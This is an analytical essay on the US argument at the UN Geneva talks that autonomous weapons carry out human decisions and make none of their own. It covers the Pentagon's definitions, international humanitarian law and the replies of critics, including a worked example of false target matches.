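# The US argument that autonomous weapons make no decision to use force, and its critics

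## The weapons, the law and the talks in Geneva

An autonomous weapon system, once activated by a person, can select and attack targets without further human action. Navies have used such weapons for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. Newer types can search an area of land or sea for targets. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva under a United Nations arms treaty to discuss whether these weapons need their own rules. The United States argues there that an autonomous weapon carries out choices people have already made, so people still make the decision to use force. Other governments, the Red Cross and campaign groups reply that a weapon that finds its own target determines part of that decision.

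### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments have never agreed on a single definition of autonomous weapons. The most widely used one comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, an internal policy for the US armed forces that the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive is meant to assign responsibility for developing and using weapons with autonomous functions, and to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage.

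The directive's glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying a particular object, person or group for attack, and engaging it means applying force. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* records that the 2012 version said "human operator" instead of "operator". The change seems to make little difference, since the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

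The US definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon does, however simple or sophisticated its computer. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States defended this approach by arguing that any technical threshold would soon be obsolete, and that what matters legally is how people use a weapon and what they expect of it. An old gun with simple radar logic can therefore qualify, while an aircraft that relies heavily on machine learning does not if a person still chooses everything it fires at. A weapon also qualifies if operators can override it but need not approve its shots, and the Pentagon calls this an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon.

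The standard example is the Phalanx Close-In Weapon System, a radar-guided rapid-fire gun on warships. Sailors put it into automatic mode when they fear an attack. Its radar then searches for fast objects closing on the ship, its computer compares their speed and course with preset criteria, and the gun fires at those that meet them. Sailors can stop the gun but don't approve each burst, because a missile may leave only seconds to react. The United States told the Secretary-General that it wrote its definition to describe weapons like this one, which militaries have used "for decades without controversy". That is a fair description of Phalanx, but Phalanx is an easy case because it shoots mainly at missiles, close to a ship whose crew can watch it work. The Pentagon requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service,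 but it exempts supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming objects.

A person selects the target of a remotely piloted drone, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon. The pilot may sit on another continent, but still watches a camera picture, chooses the truck or building to strike, and releases the missile. The same aircraft would become an autonomous weapon if engineers gave it software to find and strike targets by itself after launch.

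Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition, because Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons. Such a program might search surveillance data and propose a list of sites for an officer to accept or reject. If a weapon has a built-in recommending function, the Pentagon classes it as semi-autonomous, provided the operator still decides which targets to engage. An operator can make that decision with little thought, and the United States concedes that one who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever the machine proposes is exercising "little, if any, judgment".

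The later argument depends on the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, which is finer than these examples suggest. If a crew sees a column of tanks on a road and fires a homing missile at it, the weapon is semi-autonomous because the crew chose the column, even though the missile steers itself. If a second crew loads a description of an enemy tank model into a weapon and sends it to search a valley, that weapon is autonomous. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks can count as a target that an operator has selected, but "a particular model of tank" cannot, because it is only a class of thing. In the Pentagon's own terms, the second weapon therefore selects its target after launch.

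A stored description of this kind, called a target profile, may be a vehicle shape, a radar signal or some other pattern that sensors can match. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) objects that because a match between the surroundings and the profile triggers the strike, the user cannot know in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where.

In November 2024, negotiators in Geneva provisionally agreed to describe these weapons as able to "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without a user's intervention in those tasks. The Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) compares this wording with the Pentagon's and finds the two similar. People in Washington are still debating the terms too. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026)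 argues for updating the American definitions while keeping their structure.

### The law on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. The states in the Geneva talks agree that it applies in full to autonomous weapons but disagree about whether it is enough. Three of its principles come up constantly.

Distinction requires attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that attackers expect is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military gain they hope for. Precautions in attack are the feasible steps that attackers must take to limit civilian harm, both when planning an attack and while carrying it out. The United States lists some that suit autonomous weapons: changing where or when the weapons operate, warning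 civilians, monitoring the weapons during operation, and choosing a different munition.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar that stands beside a village market. Under the rule of distinction, the commander may target the radar, which is a military objective, but not the market stalls. Proportionality requires the commander to weigh the shoppers the blast would probably kill against the military value of disabling the radar that day. Precautions might mean striking at night, when the market is empty, or using a smaller warhead. These judgments all depend on circumstances that can change. A pilot sent to bomb the radar may see at the last moment that a crowd has gathered, and turn away.

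Now suppose the commander launches a weapon that circles over the whole district for some hours and dives on any signal that matches the radar's. The commander must make the same three assessments, but before launch, when nobody knows where or when the weapon will strike. Israel's Harpy is roughly this sort of weapon. It is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that waits in the air for a target to appear, and it homes in on radar emissions. Its manufacturer calls it fully autonomous, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts count it as a lethal autonomous weapon. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflict zones, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but no military has deployed them widely.

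### The talks and the 2019 principles

The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty with 128 member states. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a history and policy study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the treaty as a framework. It rests on two general rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), which prohibit indiscriminate attacks and weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering. Separate protocols apply those rules to particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States that want binding rules on autonomous weapons have sought another such protocol.

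The first calls for restrictions came from outside the treaty. In 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", and the following year a UN special rapporteur, Christof Heyns, urged governments to adopt national moratoriums. The CCW's members responded with informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. They then created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017 and has handled the subject since. Any member state can send a delegation, usually a mix of diplomats, lawyers, engineers and military officers, and the Red Cross and campaign groups also attend. Since 2024 the group's chair has worked through successive drafts of a "rolling text", which sets out elements for a possible international instrument.

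The group and its parent treaty both work by consensus, so a single country can block a text. A majority in Geneva that disputes the American argument therefore cannot outvote the United States, which is one reason to take the argument seriously even if one thinks it wrong. The consensus rule also helps explain why progress has been slow. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the member states gave the group two more years to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

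The group's best-known product is a list of eleven guiding principles, which the treaty's members endorsed in November 2019. The list is short and general, and appears in an annex to the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019). It confirms that IHL applies and commits states to keeping human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States must ensure accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. Another principle is that policymakers should not anthropomorphize the technology, which is relevant to the debate about whether weapons "decide" things.

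All sides quote these principles, partly because they leave the timing of human judgment open. States are to consider human responsibility "across the entire life cycle" of a weapon, and people and machines may interact at various stages of it. That suits a government that locates human judgment mostly in design and planning. Others at the talks wanted more. The chair's summary of the 2019 session includes the view that human judgments must be close in time to the attack (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2019), but the eleven principles contain no such requirement.

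A second, easily missed gap is between using a weapon and using force. The principle on responsibility concerns decisions on the use of *weapons systems*, but the Congressional Research Service's summary for Congress changed this to decisions about "the use of force". For a rifle the difference hardly matters, since firing the weapon and attacking the target are one act. With a weapon that searches a district for three hours, they are separate acts. The commander has plainly decided to use the weapon, but the two sides dispute whether that was also a decision to use force against whatever the weapon then hits.

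### The American standard and the question it raises

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States says "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within a weapon. It says less human involvement may be better for a weapon like Phalanx. Many other states and most campaigners prefer a standard that American policy avoids, "meaningful human control", under which people must keep real control over each use of force.

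The two phrases would often lead to the same result. A sailor supervising Phalanx could probably satisfy either. They lead to different results for the weapon circling above the district. Engineers decided months or years ago how closely a signal must match. An officer loaded the radar profile, and a commander set the area and the hours and ordered the launch. Some time later the sensors registered a signal and the weapon dived. None of these people picked out that radar, on that hillside, at that moment, which leaves open who decided to use force, and when.

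## What the United States argues, step by step

The United States answers that the engineers, officers and commander who designed, programmed and launched the weapon had already decided to use force, and that the weapon's dive onto the radar carried out that decision. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The law of war imposes duties on people, and on the states and armed forces they act for. It imposes none on machines.
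2. A machine is not an agent. It is a tool, and no choice of its own comes between the user's choice and the result.
3. People fixed the weapon's behaviour beforehand, through its design, its programming and the limits they placed on its use.
4. So when the weapon strikes, it carries out a decision that people made, and it makes no decision of its own to use force.

This four-step version of the argument is a reconstruction. American officials have defended the individual steps in working papers and speeches since 2017, usually while explaining Pentagon policy or opposing a proposed rule, but none of the texts used here combines all four. The reconstruction does not draw on *The Autonomy Aspect of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an American working paper that the campaign group Reaching Critical Will lists by title in its index, *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

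### The official text behind each step

Hardly anyone disputes the legal premise. In its 2019 report, the Group of Governmental Experts concluded that "IHL imposes obligations on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not machines", and the United States quoted that sentence in its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General. The group works by consensus, so governments that want a ban accepted the sentence too. The United States uses it to correct what it considers the common mistake of asking whether the weapon can comply with distinction and proportionality, as if it were a soldier. In the American view, the person using the weapon must comply, and may rely on the machine only in good faith and with due diligence.

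*Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Geneva talks, is the fullest American statement on the subject. It argues that in practice a weapon need not be programmed to assess whether something is a military objective, because a person can make that legal judgment and leave the weapon to apply a physical test. A commander can confine the weapon to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, and then using it is much like shelling the complex with artillery. Alternatively, engineers can tune its sensors to a signature that civilian objects generally lack, such as the frequencies of an enemy radar.

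The premise about agency appears in the same 2018 paper, which says that machines "are not intervening moral agents" and that people do not escape responsibility for their decisions by using a weapon with autonomous functions. American officials went on repeating the quoted phrase. The word "intervening" echoes legal usage. Lawyers ask whether somebody else's free act came between a defendant's conduct and the harm, because such an act can shift the blame. If a commander orders a gunner to shell a hilltop and the gunner chooses to shell a village, the gunner's choice intervenes. The American position is that software, however complicated, cannot intervene in this way.

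In September 2020, *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) gave two reasons for the agreed principle against anthropomorphizing these weapons. People who think of a weapon as a person may misjudge what it can do and may also conclude that its user is less responsible for the result. *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a US statement to the Geneva group three weeks later, calls the weapons "tools for human use" however sophisticated they are. It adds that the same missile can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on whether its operator fires it at a particular tank or sends it to loiter and attack whatever tanks it finds. Because the hardware is identical, the delegation asked others to consider whether their worry was about the weapon or about how people might use it.

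That example shows that autonomy can lie in how a weapon is used rather than in the machine, but it helps the American case less than it seems to. The two launches differ only in that the operator specified which tank to hit in the first and not in the second. Something other than the operator's choice must therefore explain why a particular tank was hit in the second launch.

In March 2025, the American delegate applied the premise about agency to the chair's draft text, which described an autonomous weapon as working without intervention by "a human user". According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2025), the delegate asked for "an operator" instead, because the word "human" would imply that there are also "non-human users", a category the United States rejects. Several other delegations at that meeting used the language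 the United States resists. Ireland's delegate said that states cannot delegate decisions of life and death to algorithms, and the Holy See's delegate said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. China's delegate described a closed loop inside the weapon that runs from identification through decision-making to execution.

The premise that people fixed the weapon's behaviour rests on a description of how computers work. The United States said in 2018 that machines respond to sensor inputs by applying "the algorithms or other processes with which they have been programmed". Sensors and computers therefore let personnel set when, where and how to apply force without steering the weapon the whole time. The Pentagon's directive backs this up by requiring testers to try the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat it. The weapon must also complete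 its attacks within the time its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for further input.

American officials argued in 2017, in a passage the United States repeated in 2024, that autonomous targeting lets designers think about targeting before any battle to an unusual degree. Engineers can examine what a program would do in a given situation and change it if civilians would die. The argument has some merit, because an army can train a rifleman but cannot determine in advance exactly which shots he would take and correct them.

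People fix the rule that the weapon applies, but not what its sensors will meet, so they do not fix the outcome of each match between target and profile. American texts also acknowledge that even the rule may be hard to determine. The directive tells testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" in complex surroundings, and the 2018 paper concedes that operators often cannot see how current AI systems reach their results. *Resolution 79/239 “Artificial Intelligence in the military domain”*, a 2025 US submission to the UN, lists learning from experience among the tasks that AI can perform. These concerns matter little for Phalanx, whose criteria engineers chose one by one. But when a weapon has learned to recognise vehicles from thousands of pictures, people have fixed its behaviour mainly in the sense that they chose the pictures, tested the result and accepted it.

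The American wording closest to the conclusion also comes from 2018. The United States observed that many armed forces already use weapons that find their own way to a target. Hellfire and Javelin missiles home in on something an operator has chosen. The HARM missile, which seeks radars, and the SMArt 155 artillery shell are programmed to sense whole categories of target. The United States argued that when such a projectile "selects" a target that an operator identified or that somebody programmed into it, this "does not amount to a delegation of decision-making from humans to machines". It said the projectile's programming and sensors "effectuate the intentions" of the forces using it better than a weapon without them could.

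That sentence strongly supports the conclusion but does not establish it, for two reasons. First, its examples are missiles and shells, which people fire towards a target or a place where they expect one, and the paper does not say whether the same holds for a weapon that patrols for hours. Second, carrying out somebody's intention can involve making decisions. A platoon leader ordered to keep the enemy off a bridge carries out the commander's intention by making decisions. The argument distinguishes the weapon from the platoon leader only by the premise that a machine is not an agent.

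### A claim about law and a claim about weapons

The 2018 paper presents two different claims as though they were one. It denies that anyone has delegated a decision to the machine and, two paragraphs later, argues that people remain responsible for what the machine does. The claim about responsibility is legal and modest, since only people have duties under the law of war and so only people can breach them. It is a much stronger claim that the weapon decides nothing, because that describes what happens on the battlefield.

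The claim about legal duties is separate from the claim that autonomous weapons make no decision, as a speed camera shows. Suppose a city council installs a camera and has a computer post a fine to every driver who exceeds a set speed. Traffic law gives the camera no duties. The camera is a tool whose behaviour engineers fixed, and the council has to answer for it if it fines the wrong people. So all three premises hold. Yet no official knew that a certain driver would pass at 8:14 on Tuesday, and it was the camera's measurement that determined she would be fined. One could say that the council decided to fine her, since it decided to fine everybody who speeds, or that the council decided on a policy and the machine settled her case. The same people bear the legal duties under both descriptions, so we cannot use the legal claim to determine which is right.

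A defender of the American position can reply that a machine may settle a case without deciding it, because a decision needs somebody who weighs reasons and can answer for the outcome. Neither a camera nor a missile does that. This is probably the best reading of the American texts, and it is a respectable account of the word "decision". But it makes the claim that weapons decide nothing true of every machine by definition, however much people leave to it, including a weapon that roamed an ocean for a year choosing its own targets.

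The reply also does not show that a person decided to hit a particular truck. Even if the weapon did not decide this, perhaps nobody did. A soldier who buries a mine decides to mine the road, but few would say that he also decided to kill the farmer who steps on it the next spring. The argument needs another premise, which the 2018 paper leaves unstated: whoever adopts a general rule and puts it into effect thereby decides each of its applications. That is natural to say in some cases but strained in others, such as the mine, and the legal premise does not distinguish between them.

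### Where American texts speak of machines deciding

American lawyers have sometimes said that weapons do make decisions, which suggests that the official view is not simply that weapons decide nothing. The 2018 paper explains the Pentagon's requirement of human judgment as "a deliberate decision to permit weapons that are programmed to make 'decisions'" related to targeting. The inner quotation marks are in the original and presumably signal that the word is a metaphor. But in the next paragraph the United States wrote, without such marks, that militaries have already used autonomy sensibly in "determining whether and when to engage targets". Determining whether and when to attack is very nearly what most people mean by deciding to use force.

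The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, its legal handbook for the armed forces, distinguishes legal determinations from factual ones. In a passage that the United States quoted in 2024, the manual says that the law does not require weapons to make *legal* determinations, even if one might describe a weapon as capable of "factual determinations, such as whether to fire the weapon". The distinction makes sense for some questions. A computer can determine a signal's frequency and leave a lawyer or commander to decide whether things emitting that frequency are military objectives. But "whether to fire" is an odd example of a factual determination, because it is a question about what to do, unlike the question of whether the object ahead is a tank. The passage may mean only that the weapon detects the conditions under which people have told it to fire, but if so, its wording concedes more than it needs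 to.

In the same 2024 document, officials wrote that autonomous weapons are "fundamentally different from other weapons" because users can rely on them to select and engage targets. They concluded that such weapons need different safeguards during development and before they enter service. But it is hard to see what the fundamental difference would be unless selecting a target settles something that a person would otherwise have settled.

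The American delegate spoke more loosely at the March 2025 session. As Varella (2025) recorded for Reaching Critical Will in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 2*, the delegate imagined a computer "used to make a decision on a battlefield that saves lives". Using it, the delegate said, would be more ethical and more consistent with the law than letting civilians die in order to keep life-and-death decisions away from machines. This may mean only that a person uses the computer to make a decision, as one uses a calculator to do a sum. But the remark is a stronger reply to opponents if the delegate was accepting that the machine decides and denying that this is wrong when it saves civilians. One spoken remark in a long debate is weak evidence, but it suggests that the humanitarian case for these weapons does not depend on the claim that machines decide nothing. Varella disputes the humanitarian case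 itself, pointing to the civilian toll of supposedly precise drones.

The American conclusion is hardest to reconcile with what the United States said in 2018 about "unintended engagements". It explained that even an attack on an authorised target can be unintended if the facts change significantly between the authorisation and the strike, for example because a cease-fire has been negotiated in the meantime. This is sensible policy, but it means that a weapon can work exactly as people programmed it to and still strike a target that the commander no longer intends to attack. Anyone who argues that every strike simply executes a human decision therefore has to specify whether they mean the commander's authorisation at launch or the commander's intention at impact.

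These passages are all compatible with the legal claim, since an official can hold both that a weapon determines when to fire and that its user is fully responsible for using it. They are hard to reconcile with the descriptive claim unless American lawyers reserve the word "decision" for people and call the machine's equivalent a "determination".

### Judgment and control

The United States describes the human role as *judgment over the use of force* and objects to calling it control. The 2018 paper illustrates the difference with two examples. An operator who presses a button by reflex may control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment. The second example is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control from the pilot when its software detects that the aircraft is about to fly into the ground, and returns it once the danger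 has passed. The aircraft does what the pilot wants even though the pilot is not controlling it during those seconds.

The button-presser is a good example. Anyone who wants people to keep a real role in the use of force should worry about an operator who approves whatever appears on the screen, and requiring only that a person operate the controls would not solve the problem. The example shows that human control is not enough, but it doesn't show that control is unnecessary.

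The comparison with the collision system is weak support for this. A pilot in normal flight practically always wants to avoid the ground. The engineers knew this when they wrote the software, and nothing the pilot learns in the last few seconds is likely to change it. A commander's wish to destroy a radar, however, depends on who is standing next to it. The collision system also returns control of the aircraft to the pilot. The example therefore supports automation where a person's intention is constant and easy to specify in advance, which may well describe a ship's crew facing a missile. It offers little support for automation where the intention depends on circumstances that emerge later.

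The United States also defended this preference on legal grounds. In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement to the same group, it argued that IHL requires distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that "human control" is one means among others of achieving them, not a requirement as such. In 2018 it had made a related argument from the existing protocols to the weapons treaty, which regulate the effects of mines and other arms on civilians without setting a general standard for how people must control a weapon. It also raised the practical objection that control systems differ so much from one weapon to another that lessons about one may be of little use for the next.

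Yet American officials do not always object to the word "control". The 2018 paper argues that "smart" weapons have increased states' control over the use of force, because a guided shell goes where its users want more often than an unguided one. The paper mostly objects to manual control of the weapon itself, and its critics partly agree on that point. At the Geneva group's second session of 2026, the Red Cross delegate said that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon system, but does require people to control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them (transcript, United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The example of the collision system does not address that requirement.

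The United States resists a control standard partly because of what it might forbid. In 2025 it told the UN that a vague new standard such as "meaningful human control" could prohibit uses of AI that many militaries have engaged in for decades, and it dismissed the phrase as a political slogan. It traced those uses back to the computers that calculated artillery firing tables and the fire-control computers that aimed ships' guns in the Second World War. The worry about vagueness is fair, but "appropriate levels of human judgment" is hardly more exact, and the United States calls that phrase's flexibility a virtue. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the American delegation again rejected "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care".

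### Three uses of autonomy and the hard one

The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) sorts the ways armed forces use autonomous functions into categories. These categories are a useful test of the American argument, and the 2020 commentary turned them into proposed conclusions for the Geneva group.

Sometimes a commander or operator intends to strike a specific target or group of targets, and autonomy makes the strike more accurate. The obvious example is a homing missile fired at a tank that the operator has seen. The American conclusion is most convincing in this case, because a person chose the tank and the missile's "selection" amounts to tracking it.

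Sometimes a machine only informs a human decision, for instance by assessing that a building is a military objective. The commander still decides what to strike, so the United States does not need to argue in this case that a weapon makes no decision. In 2020 it proposed that the lawfulness of relying on such an assessment should depend on how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, whether the commander gives the assessment proper weight beside other intelligence, and how urgent the situation is. There is a real danger that a commander will reflexively approve a strike based on the machine's assessment.

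In the remaining use, the one that matters, a weapon may find and attack "specific targets that the commander or operator did not know of" when it was activated. In their numbered conclusions, the officials described this situation even more frankly, as one in which the operator "has not expressly intended to strike a specific target or group of targets". On the American government's own account, then, nobody had the eventual target in mind at launch. The loitering anti-tank missile and the weapon circling over the district are both examples of this use.

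The commentary describes two ways to use such a weapon consistently with distinction. The commander can confine it to an area that is itself a military objective, as with the headquarters complex. Or the commander can intend to make *potential* targets the object of attack, provided the weapon is reliable enough at directing force against them and not at other things. An active protection system, for example, shoots down projectiles coming at whatever it protects. Its users want it to stop every one, even though they do not know in advance which projectiles will arrive.

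According to the United States, commanders should assess proportionality for the whole area and period in which the weapon will operate. They should consider whether civilians are likely to be present, how well the weapon identifies military objectives, and what danger its strikes pose to people nearby. They should also consider how many genuine targets the area probably contains and how much any precautions would help. Against the expected harm, they may weigh military benefits that do not depend on hitting a particular target, such as forcing the enemy to divert resources or change route. As precautions, the commentary suggests warnings, monitoring, and mechanisms that disable the weapon, for example by making a torpedo sink to the bottom if it misses.

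This is a serious account of how a person could use such a weapon lawfully, and it adds to the bare argument by explaining that the human decision is conditional. The person decides that the weapon will strike if something of a certain description appears in a certain place during certain hours. This is a real decision, just as a captain who switches on a defensive gun has decided that the ship will fire on incoming missiles. It would be pedantic to insist that nobody decided to shoot down a missile when one comes.

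That description is easy to accept for the gun because the captain would want to stop any incoming missile in almost any circumstances, so the gun tests for nearly the same condition the captain cares about. The two conditions can differ greatly for the radar-hunting weapon, because its commander wants to destroy enemy radars when the harm to civilians would not be excessive, while the weapon tests only for a radar signal. Requiring reliability does not solve this problem, because a weapon that is perfectly reliable at finding radars could still attack one beside a crowded market.

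## What the weapon settles after activation

Before launch, nobody could load information into the weapon about whether a market stands beside the radar. Many similar facts enter at different points between the weapon's preparation and its strike. Following one attack step by step shows which of these facts a human decision covers.

### One attack in order

The weapon that circles over a district looking for enemy radar vehicles might carry a camera as well as a radio receiver. Before launch, people load a target profile, which might combine the radar's signal with the outline of the truck that carries it. They also set the boundaries of the area, the hours of operation, and perhaps a maximum number of strikes. They decide more at this step than at any other, including that vehicles of this kind are military objectives. They leave open whether any such vehicle is in the district that day,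 how many there are, and what stands next to them.

Software that compares a sensor picture with a profile usually returns a score rather than a plain yes or no, so somebody also has to set a threshold, the score at which the weapon treats an object as a match. With a low threshold, the weapon misses few radars but hits more things that merely look like radars, and a high threshold has the opposite effect. This choice matters because it trades missed targets against other people's lives. But whoever makes it is deciding how close a resemblance must be in general, without any particular object in mind.

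The commander who orders the launch sets the afternoon of the search, and therefore its weather and traffic, but knows only some of the conditions in advance. Under the American definition, no one has to do anything more once the weapon has been activated.

The sensors then collect data. The weapon's engineers determined what the camera can resolve and which frequencies the receiver can pick up. The data also depend on the weapon's route and on people on the ground who may know nothing about the weapon, such as a driver who parks under a tree, a farmer who throws a tarpaulin over a trailer, or an enemy engineer who builds a decoy.

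The software scores the data the sensors have collected. An ordinary program always gives the same score for the same data, so in a sense the engineers fixed the score long in advance. But they did so only by writing a rule that covers all possible data, and nobody has looked at the particular data the weapon is scoring.

If the score passes the threshold, one vehicle becomes the target without any human act at that point. A minute earlier the weapon might have struck any of several hundred vehicles, or none. Now it will strike this one unless somebody monitoring it intervenes. People chose the warhead and accepted its blast radius, but who will be inside that radius is not settled until the weapon strikes.

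The amount of automation in a weapon is a poor guide to how much it settles. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) separates four functions of a weapon: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A precision-guided munition moves, triggers and sometimes navigates autonomously, but does not target autonomously. In Samsung's SGR-1 sentry gun, motion detectors do the targeting, and the other functions are not autonomous. A guided missile can therefore automate nearly everything that happens after launch and still leave the choice of target to a person. In the attack over the district, crossing the threshold matters most, because nobody had picked out that vehicle beforehand or has to approve the shot afterwards.

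### Identifying and selecting

In March 2025 the Red Cross's delegate in Geneva defined "identify" as determining a general target profile, or a list of potential targets, to put into a system, according to the United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. To "select" is to match a specific person or object against that list or profile. By these definitions, people did the identifying in the attack over the district when they approved a class of target, and the weapon selected a specific member of that class. The delegate wanted the proposed rules to cover such a weapon even if people do all the identifying, because no human selects the specific target.

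American officials use the words differently. At the morning meeting that day, according to the United Nations transcript, the American delegate had said that weapons which "can identify, select, and engage targets" already exist. Phalanx does not write its own target profile, so by "identify" the delegate must have meant something that happens after activation, such as recognising an object as a missile. This is awkward for the American argument because it means the weapon takes over both of the tasks that precede an attack, rather than just one, as in the Red Cross's vocabulary.

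The difference in usage also explains a long dispute over the draft's phrase "identify and/or select" targets. The United States wanted plain "and" because it considered both functions essential and neither a substitute for the other. Israel's delegate wanted to add the word "independently" to exclude homing missiles, which people launch towards a specific target and which only pinpoint it on the way. Sierra Leone's delegate feared that the wrong wording would exclude weapons whose users do the identifying while the weapon selects and engages. That fear is justified if "identify" has its Red Cross meaning, because people load the profile into practically every weapon, and the wording would therefore exclude practically all of them. It would exclude hardly any under the American meaning. By December 2025 the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had "identify, select, and engage". A month later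 Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) repeated the worry that "identify" could narrow the scope.

In September 2026 the group's chair removed much of the ambiguity by distinguishing a group of targets that personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, from a category "within which the system itself determines which objects" to engage. A weapon sent after such a category still fits the text's description. In the United Nations transcript, no delegation disputes this distinction when the chair invites comments. It closely follows the one the Pentagon draws between a formation of tanks and a model of tank. So there is little dispute left about whether the weapon determines which member of the class it hits. The remaining dispute is whether determining this is part of deciding to use force.

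### Four radars and four hundred other vehicles

In an invented example, several of these weapons search a district, with enough munitions to strike everything that matches. The district contains 4 enemy radar vehicles and 400 other vehicles, including lorries, buses and ambulances. At the threshold people have chosen, the software matches 95% of the radar vehicles and 1% of the others.

The expected number of correct matches is 4 × 0.95 = 3.8, and of wrong ones 400 × 0.01 = 4. Slightly more than half of the strikes therefore hit the wrong vehicle, even though the software wrongly matches only one in a hundred of the other vehicles. If its errors are independent, the chance of no wrong matches is 0.99^400, a little under 2%.

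The result depends on the two matching rates and the two counts of vehicles. People can influence all four to some extent, but they control the rates much better than the counts.

| Invented case | Radar vehicles matched | Other vehicles matched | Right strikes expected | Wrong strikes expected | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original search | 95% of 4 | 1% of 400 | 3.8 | 4 | 51% |
| Stricter threshold | 80% of 4 | 0.1% of 400 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 11% |
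| Emptier district | 95% of 4 | 1% of 40 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Market day | 95% of 4 | 1% of 800 | 3.8 | 8 | 68% |

The stricter threshold and the emptier district support the US argument, because they show that engineers and commanders can greatly reduce errors before launch. American guidance tells commanders to consider these factors. The market day supports the critics, because the wrong strikes doubled when more people drove into town, even though the weapon, the profile and the threshold were the same as in the original search.

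Even in the original search, an officer who had read the test results and counted the traffic could have foreseen about four wrong strikes, but not which lorries they would hit. Engineers chose the threshold and a commander chose the district, but nobody chose those four lorries. The Pentagon would call these strikes unintended engagements, and who is responsible for them is a separate problem. They are a problem for the argument about decisions because the weapon cannot have been carrying out a decision to attack the four lorries when nobody had made one. It was applying a rule that people had adopted in order to attack something else.

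A defender can reply that artillery has always worked like this. No gunner chooses where each shell lands, and armies have long known how widely shells scatter. The comparison is partly fair, but shells scatter around the point the gunner aimed at, so the gunner can find out what is near it. False matches can occur anywhere in the district where something resembles the target profile. They also need not be random, since software that mistakes one make of refrigerated lorry for a radar carrier may well do so every time one goes by.

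### Tracing the choice back to people

The best defence of the American view is that the choice does not belong to the machine, even if all of this is true. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), the philosopher Michael Robillard answered two objections to autonomous weapons. Robert Sparrow had argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what the weapons do. Purves and colleagues had argued that moral reasoning cannot be reduced to code and that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. Robillard replied that both objections incoherently assume that the weapon makes genuine decisions yet is not responsible for them.

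Robillard argued that an autonomous weapon is either a genuine agent or a social institution in physical form, meaning a set of procedures that people devised, running on a computer. If it is an agent, it bears responsibility, and it also has rights or interests that its owners may violate by reprogramming it or making it fight. In a companion essay, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), he held that it makes no moral difference whether such procedures run as software or as "an office building full of workers". He concluded that there are "no killer robots, just us".

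Robillard's account fits the case of the four lorries rather well. An engineer picked the test pictures, an official accepted an error rate of 1%, and a commander picked a busy district. Together, their decisions produced a result that none of them chose, as often happens in large organisations. Robillard's account is more realistic than official American texts, which tend to describe a strike as the direct result of a single commander's intention.

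Kate Conroy (formerly Devitt) reached a similar conclusion from engineering and ethics in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), speaking at an international Red Cross conference that October. She traced people's horror at these weapons to three fears: that machines have their own ideas about whom to harm, that humans are missing from the decision, and that the machines don't know enough to be accurate. She answered the first fear by saying that humans design, deploy and control every such system, so the weapons are "extensions of human will". She answered the second by saying that most modern weapons already leave a gap in time and space between a decision and its impact.

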